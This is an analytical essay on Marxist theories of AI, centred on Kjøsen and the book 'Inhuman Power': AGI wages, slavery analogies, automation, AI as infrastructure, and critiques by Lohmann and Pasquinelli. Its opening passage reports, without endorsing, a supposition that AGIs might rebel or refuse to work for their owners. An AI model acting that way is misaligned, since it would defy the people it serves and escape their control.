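AGIs could come to earn wages even if no firm wanted to pay them. A legislature might forbid people to own AGIs, as legislatures once abolished slavery, or the AGIs might refuse to work unpaid. Renaud and Cockshott think that robots able to do everything people do would need an equally complex inner life and would have the same motives, including the motive to rebel. Wright doubts that machines equal to us would take our orders. In either case, AGIs would earn wages because their owners had lost a political struggle, and those wages might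 well exceed the cost of their electricity.

Marx's remarks on slavery both support and challenge Kjøsen's argument. In the second volume of *Capital*, he compares buying a slave to an outlay on fixed capital, which the owner recovers gradually over the slave's working life. This supports Kjøsen, because slaves have every human ability and their classification still depends on their being owned. But in the first volume, Marx writes that once planters in the American South were growing cotton for export, they sought surplus-value itself rather than a certain quantity of useful goods. If slaves could produce surplus-value, wages are not necessary for it, and an owned AGI might produce it too. A value-form reader could reply that the planters sold their cotton in a world market that wage labour already dominated, but the first owned AGIs would also be producing for such a market.

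Kjøsen does not appear to have explained why a firm would want a machine that creates value. He sets out the conditions under which a machine would create value, and he could be right about those conditions even if no firm ever had a reason to meet them.

Larry Lohmann doubts that there will be an AGI to employ. In *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026), he dismisses as "false propaganda" the claim that "scaling", or training larger models with more data and computing power, might someday produce one. That dismissal is very confident, given how far AI had advanced by 2026. Kjøsen does not appear to have replied to Lohmann, but his argument does not depend on any particular method of building AGI.

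Lohmann's account of labour is a more serious challenge to Kjøsen's argument. Lohmann describes living labour through its movement, rhythms and rules, and calls for more careful political attention to the category of "life". If labour has to be alive in that sense, software would not become a worker by having a contract and an electricity bill to pay. Kjøsen would have to show that Marx's "living labour" means labour that somebody sells and performs now, as opposed to labour stored up in machines, and that it does not require a living body.

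## “Inhuman Power” and the work since 2019

Kjøsen and Steinhoff read accelerationist theory together as doctoral students before joining Dyer-Witheford for the Hofstra panel. A second event, at the University of Toronto in March 2018, dealt with workers' resistance in the platform economy. The three credit it with inspiring much of their account of struggles over AI. The left-wing publisher Pluto Press published the book the following year.

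All three men are credited with the whole book, but their separate work suggests what each contributed. Kjøsen had been writing about androids and value since 2013. Steinhoff was interviewing workers and managers in the AI industry for his doctorate. In the acknowledgements of *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) thanks Kjøsen for having "initiated me into the rites of value form analysis".

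Dyer-Witheford came from autonomist Marxism, which grew out of the Italian workers' movement of the 1960s and stresses what workers can do against capital. In the 1990s, many autonomists came to believe that workers could turn computers and networks to their own ends. Dyer-Witheford had contributed to that view, and in DigiLabour's August 2019 interview, *Dyer-Witheford*, he said some "auto-critique" was in order. He also called his answers "a personal interpretation" and said his co-authors might emphasise other parts of the book, so his remarks are not evidence of what Kjøsen thinks.

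### Against two views on the left

The introduction criticises left-wing writers who minimise AI, using Astra Taylor's essay "The Automation Charade" (2018) as its example. The essay belongs to a body of work on the people behind supposedly automatic systems, such as data cleaners. According to Khreiche, the book accepts that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but holds that these critics underestimate the technology. Dyer-Witheford conceded to DigiLabour that the charge of hype contained "a large part of truth" for the moment, but doubted that it would hold in the long run.

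The other targets are the left accelerationists and related writers, such as Paul Mason and Aaron Bastani, who expect automation to help people leave capitalism behind. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that nobody can know where AI will lead, and that this should cause "political vertigo". They do not take a position halfway between the two views.

"Inhuman Power" calls the present stage "actually-existing AI-capitalism", after "actually-existing socialism", a phrase people on the left once used for the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. In this stage, companies are experimenting with AI and adopting it unevenly. It might last a long time, collapse, or lead to a transformed capitalism or a different kind of society, a forecast so broad that almost no outcome could prove it wrong. The book's main thesis is much bolder. The introduction identifies AI with "the power of autonomous capital",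 and the title comes from a sentence Marx wrote in 1844 about an "inhuman power" that rules over everything.

### AI as "means of cognition"

Chapter 1 argues that AI could become one of the general conditions of production, the shared infrastructure that Kjøsen had discussed in his dissertation in connection with container ports. Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, said in 2016 that AI would be "the new electricity". If AI does become infrastructure, firms will depend on it every day, as they depend on power and roads, and will organise their business around it. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues call AI of this kind the "means of cognition", by analogy with Marx's means of production.

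Companies can still charge for a "general" condition of production. Dyer-Witheford pointed out to DigiLabour that railway tycoons made fortunes from one in the nineteenth century. He expected Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and IBM in the United States, and Baidu and Alibaba in China, to sell AI to other businesses, mostly through the cloud. As *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* summarises the chapter, these companies have an advantage because they control cloud computing, own very large data sets and employ most of the leading specialists.

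AI companies also give software away. Almost all AI projects at the time used open-source toolkits, which anyone may use and modify, and companies spoke of "democratising" AI. "Inhuman Power" treats this as a business strategy, because open-source projects provide free programming, help with recruitment and attract users to a company's platform. Khreiche interprets Microsoft's purchase of GitHub, the site where programmers share code, in the same way. Microsoft once protected its software with strict licences, and now expects to grow by controlling the means of cognition.

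The comparison with electricity better supports the claim that other firms will come to depend on AI than the claim that a few firms will keep control of it. Many countries took electricity into public ownership or regulated its price, and they could do the same with AI.

### Work, daily life and seven struggles

The second chapter takes up the autonomist idea of the "social factory", which holds that capital organises schools, homes and shops as well as workplaces, so people can resist it in all of them. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues accept this description but doubt its optimism about resistance. From the 1970s, companies responded to militant industrial workers with what the book calls fixes. They automated factories and offices, moved production to lower-wage countries, and shifted money from production into finance. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of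 following rules written by a programmer, continues this automation.

*Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* repeats several of the chapter's examples. Robots cut Amazon's order-processing time by a fifth, while the people beside them worked under heavy pressure for low pay. In 2018 human traders carried out 10 per cent of share trading, algorithms handled half, and passive funds accounted for the rest. The International Transport Forum projected in 2017 that driverless technology could replace 4.4 million of the 6.4 million truck drivers in the United States and Europe. Such a projection counts the jobs a technology might be able to do, which may differ from the number firms will cut.

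The people who build AI are in the same position. According to the chapter, highly paid data scientists and badly paid data cleaners may both be "working themselves out of a job". Steinhoff tested this part of the argument in his dissertation. Autonomists of the later school claimed that knowledge workers were gaining independence from capital, and he reasoned that this independence should be easiest to see in the AI industry. He found instead that managers kept control of the work and that parts of it were being automated. Steinhoff concluded that the theory "mistakes obsolescence for autonomy". His interviews are good evidence about control in one industry at one time, but they can't show how many of those workers AI will eventually replace.

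The book makes no firm forecast about unemployment in general. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that the debate was stale, with computer scientists predicting sudden mass job losses and economists expecting new jobs to replace the old ones. He thought a "slow tsunami" more likely, in which AI would make work less secure and split it into well-paid elite jobs and menial ones, perhaps for decades, before any general crisis.

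The chapter also covers life outside work, using the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler's idea of "grammatisation", the breaking up of a continuous activity into separate units, as the alphabet does with speech. Machine learning does this to movements, friendships and viewing habits. It then predicts what people will do, and because the predictions determine what people see next, they can help bring about the predicted behaviour.

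Against all this the book sets a "heptagon of struggles", seven conflicts that were already under way in 2019:

- Warehouse workers, couriers and online data workers were resisting management by algorithm.
- Technology workers were protesting against their employers' contracts with the military and border police.
- Campaigners were opposing surveillance, including facial recognition.
- Others were fighting race and gender discrimination by software used in hiring, policing and welfare.
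- Residents were contesting corporate plans for "smart cities" full of sensors.
- Users were leaving social networks after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited Facebook data.
- A wider public "techlash" was demanding regulation or the break-up of the largest firms.

Dyer-Witheford admitted that none of these movements necessarily had AI as its central demand, but called AI an "invisible attractor" around which they were forming. This is the least secure step in the chapter, because a courier who gets a better pay formula and a campaigner who wins a ban on facial recognition may both be satisfied without noticing that they were on the same side.

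### Could AI serve communism?

The book's conclusion discusses a dispute among Marxists over logistics, the subject of Kjøsen's dissertation. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* recounts the dispute. Alberto Toscano criticised the Invisible Committee, a French radical group, for seeing supply chains only as targets for sabotage, when a socialist economy might need them. Jasper Bernes replied that companies had built modern logistics to exploit cheap labour around the world. In his view, workers could not keep only the good parts, because logistics is a connected network.

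Dyer-Witheford and colleagues apply this to AI. They reject the hope that enough AI built by capitalist firms will lead to socialism, but they do not want people simply to smash it. They propose that society expropriate the AI companies, own the technology collectively, develop it for different purposes and shorten working hours. They scorn the popular combination of automation and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour that it would leave "an entirely disempowered proletariat" inside an economy that capital still ran. People who live on a payment from the state can't stop production by going on strike.

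The authors disagree about what should come next. According to Dyer-Witheford, some of his co-authors were interested in a communist transhumanism, which would use technology to enhance human abilities under common ownership. He leaned towards "degrowth", a deliberate reduction of economic activity combined with a worldwide levelling of wealth. He feared that a socialism committed to endless expansion would need more and more AI, and so it too would make people obsolete.

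Dyer-Witheford did not say which co-author he had in mind, but Steinhoff and Kjøsen went on to edit a special issue on the subject for the journal New Proposals (2021). In their introduction, they point out that early transhumanists included socialists such as the Russian philosopher Alexander Bogdanov and the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, and they attribute the movement's later support for capitalism to history rather than to anything inherent in transhumanism. They also published Jeff Noonan's argument that the two projects can't be combined, because transhumanists want to overcome the limits of organic life while Marxists want to overcome class oppression. Steinhoff, in his own article, calls Marxism inherently transhumanist. Kjøsen wrote no separate article for the issue, and in the joint introduction he and Steinhoff ask only that Marxists take transhumanism seriously, so it is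 not clear how far he agrees with Steinhoff.

### Where the book locates the danger

Dyer-Witheford and colleagues argue that the danger of AI comes from capital's drive to escape its dependence on labour. Workers have power over employers because employers need them. They write in Chapter 1 that companies develop AI to gain "unprecedented independence from labour", and each step in that direction takes away some of the workers' power. In the extreme case, as Dyer-Witheford put it, "capital becomes free from the human".

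By the book's argument, an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could still be a disaster for everyone else, if the owner wanted to do without them. Many AI safety researchers worry instead about systems that pursue goals their designers never intended. Kjøsen does not appear to have published anything on AI regulation or on technical alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow their designers' intentions. Pluto's author note lists his subjects as AI, logistics, retailing, and the overlap between Marxist economics and media theory.

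The "drive" comes from companies that each try to cut their own costs, not from any company's plan to free capital as a whole from labour. They act under the competitive pressure that Kjøsen had described in 2013, so persuading individual executives would not help much. But this explanation leaves out the problem of making an AI follow its instructions. Even after expropriation, a collectively owned AI could misunderstand its instructions or work around them just as a company's could, and a communist society would have to deal with that too.

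### What reviewers made of it

Khreiche liked the treatment of AI as infrastructure best, because it connects online piecework, the gig economy and everyday use of the big platforms. He complained that the book says little about ecology, even where the subject comes up naturally, as with smart-city sensors that both use energy and monitor its use. He also thought the chapter on AGI could have done much more with science fiction, which the book uses only for a few illustrations. Ozancan Bozkurt, who reviewed the book in *Lectio Socialis* in 2023, disagreed about the fiction, which he thought strengthened the method, but he too wanted more on climate.

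The point about ecology is more damaging. The authors are divided between two futures, one of which is degrowth, and readers have little basis for choosing between them without an account of how much energy and material AI uses. *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence* touches on the question when it notes that data centres contribute to global warming while enthusiasts promise that AI will save the planet.

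That essay is sympathetic and mostly summary. Brian Justie's 2020 review approached the book through the "Fragment on Machines", a passage of the *Grundrisse* that gave autonomists much of their theory. Sanja Petkovska published another short review in 2024. On Pluto's page for the book, the warmest praise comes from Nick Srnicek, one of the left accelerationists the book attacks, who calls it "fascinating and pioneering".

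### Does automation always need people?

The Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli starts from much the same reading of Marx but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Vectors for Workers*, Pasquinelli (2025) defends what he calls a labour theory of automation. The theory goes back to Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating engines, who observed that once a manufacturer has divided a job into simple steps, somebody can build a tool for each step and join the tools into a machine. The machine therefore copies a way of organising work that people had already developed. In Pasquinelli's view, AI does this for society as a whole, because companies train models on what enormous numbers of people have written, drawn and clicked.

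Automation is therefore never autonomous, because people keep changing how they live and work, and the models need fresh data to keep up. Pasquinelli's main evidence is model collapse, the decline in quality researchers have found when they train a model on text from other models. He also expects AI to move many workers into new jobs after replacing them in old ones, until the market is saturated and profits fall.

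This is a serious objection to the idea of capital without people, but it conflates two kinds of dependence. A company may need human language and culture for its training data without needing to employ the people who make them. It can collect a novelist's books or a programmer's code without paying a wage, and the novelist or programmer can't withdraw the work afterwards. This kind of dependence gives people much less power than workers have when they can stop working.

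The evidence from model collapse is also out of date. Pasquinelli said in November 2025 that model collapse was making language models' output increasingly inconsistent, but the models have become much more capable since then. Developers can train a model on its own answers if they can check them, for instance by running the code it writes, and leave out the mistakes. His argument is stronger for things that only people can judge, such as whether a joke is funny.

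### Kjøsen's later work

Steinhoff, Kjøsen and Dyer-Witheford wrote together again in the afterword to *(De)Automating the Future*, a collection on automation by Fehrle, Lieber and Ramírez. "Stagnation", the first word of their title, "Stagnation, Circulation, and the Automated Abyss", refers to the main rival explanation of why good jobs are scarce. Aaron Benanav and Jason E. Smith, who has a chapter in the same volume, blame decades of weak investment and slow growth, and think robots have had little to do with it. The collection also has a chapter by Benjamin Ferschli on the "impossibility" of automation and its relation to value, the question on which Kjøsen's earlier argument had most depended.

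Other Marxists doubted dramatic forecasts. In *Marx and the Robots*, Butollo and Nuss collected essays on farms, factories and crowdworking platforms, including a long history of the "factory without people". Pluto published this book too, in 2022, and advertised it as a sober alternative to "breathless techno-pessimist dystopias", a phrase some readers would apply to *Inhuman Power*.

The three authors discussed their book again in the 2025 online seminar at King's College London, with Tongyu Wu, a sociologist who studies the Chinese workers who label data for AI. By then Steinhoff was teaching at University College Dublin and had published his own book on labour in the AI industry, and Dyer-Witheford had co-written another book, on big technology companies.

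Kjøsen had returned to the subject of circulation. King's College London lists his current research topics as metrology and the economic agency of smart appliances. He does not appear to have published on either yet, but both fit his earlier work. Metrology bears on circulation because goods must be weighed, counted or timed before they can be exchanged in definite proportions. Pasquinelli gives Marxists another reason to study measurement, as he argues that new ways of measuring work have repeatedly led to new machines for doing it.

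In his 2013 article, Kjøsen described the buyer as a role with a program, which a machine might carry out as well as a person. An appliance such as a refrigerator that orders milk when the last carton is nearly empty would be a modest example. It chooses when to buy and perhaps which brand, but it spends its owner's money, so it is closer to a servant sent to the shop than to the waged AGI of chapter 3, which would buy electricity for itself.

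### The book and the AI of 2026

Three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chapter 1 of "Inhuman Power" used chatbots to show how AI might become infrastructure, and predicted that they would replace online shops and help desks as the way people deal with companies. The book was right to focus on chatbots but underestimated how widely they would be used, since people now also write, study and program with them. Dyer-Witheford told DigiLabour in 2019 that general AI was still "very much the stuff" of science fiction. Seven years later, AI agents write and test software for hours without supervision, which makes it much harder to attribute what AI does to hidden human labour.

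The book's prediction about concentrated ownership has held up better than its list of leading companies. Google is still among the leaders, but the introduction mentions OpenAI only as Elon Musk's non-profit, and Anthropic, now another leading developer, did not exist in 2019. Newcomers broke in with enormous amounts of money and computing power, roughly as the book's account of concentration would suggest. Some companies, many of them Chinese, also publish models that anyone can download. This loosens the largest firms' hold, though running the biggest of these models still requires owning or renting expensive hardware.

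Users usually pay for AI by subscription or by the token, a fragment of text used as the billing unit. Pasquinelli remarks that workers increasingly have to buy tokens to do their jobs, and so pay to automate part of their own work. The payment goes to the company that runs the model. The agent receives nothing, owns nothing and has no labour-power to sell.

By Kjøsen's test, today's agents are fixed capital, however capable they are and even when they replace programmers. If a software firm profits from an agent's work, the surplus-value behind that profit has to come from human workers, as with the robot taxis.
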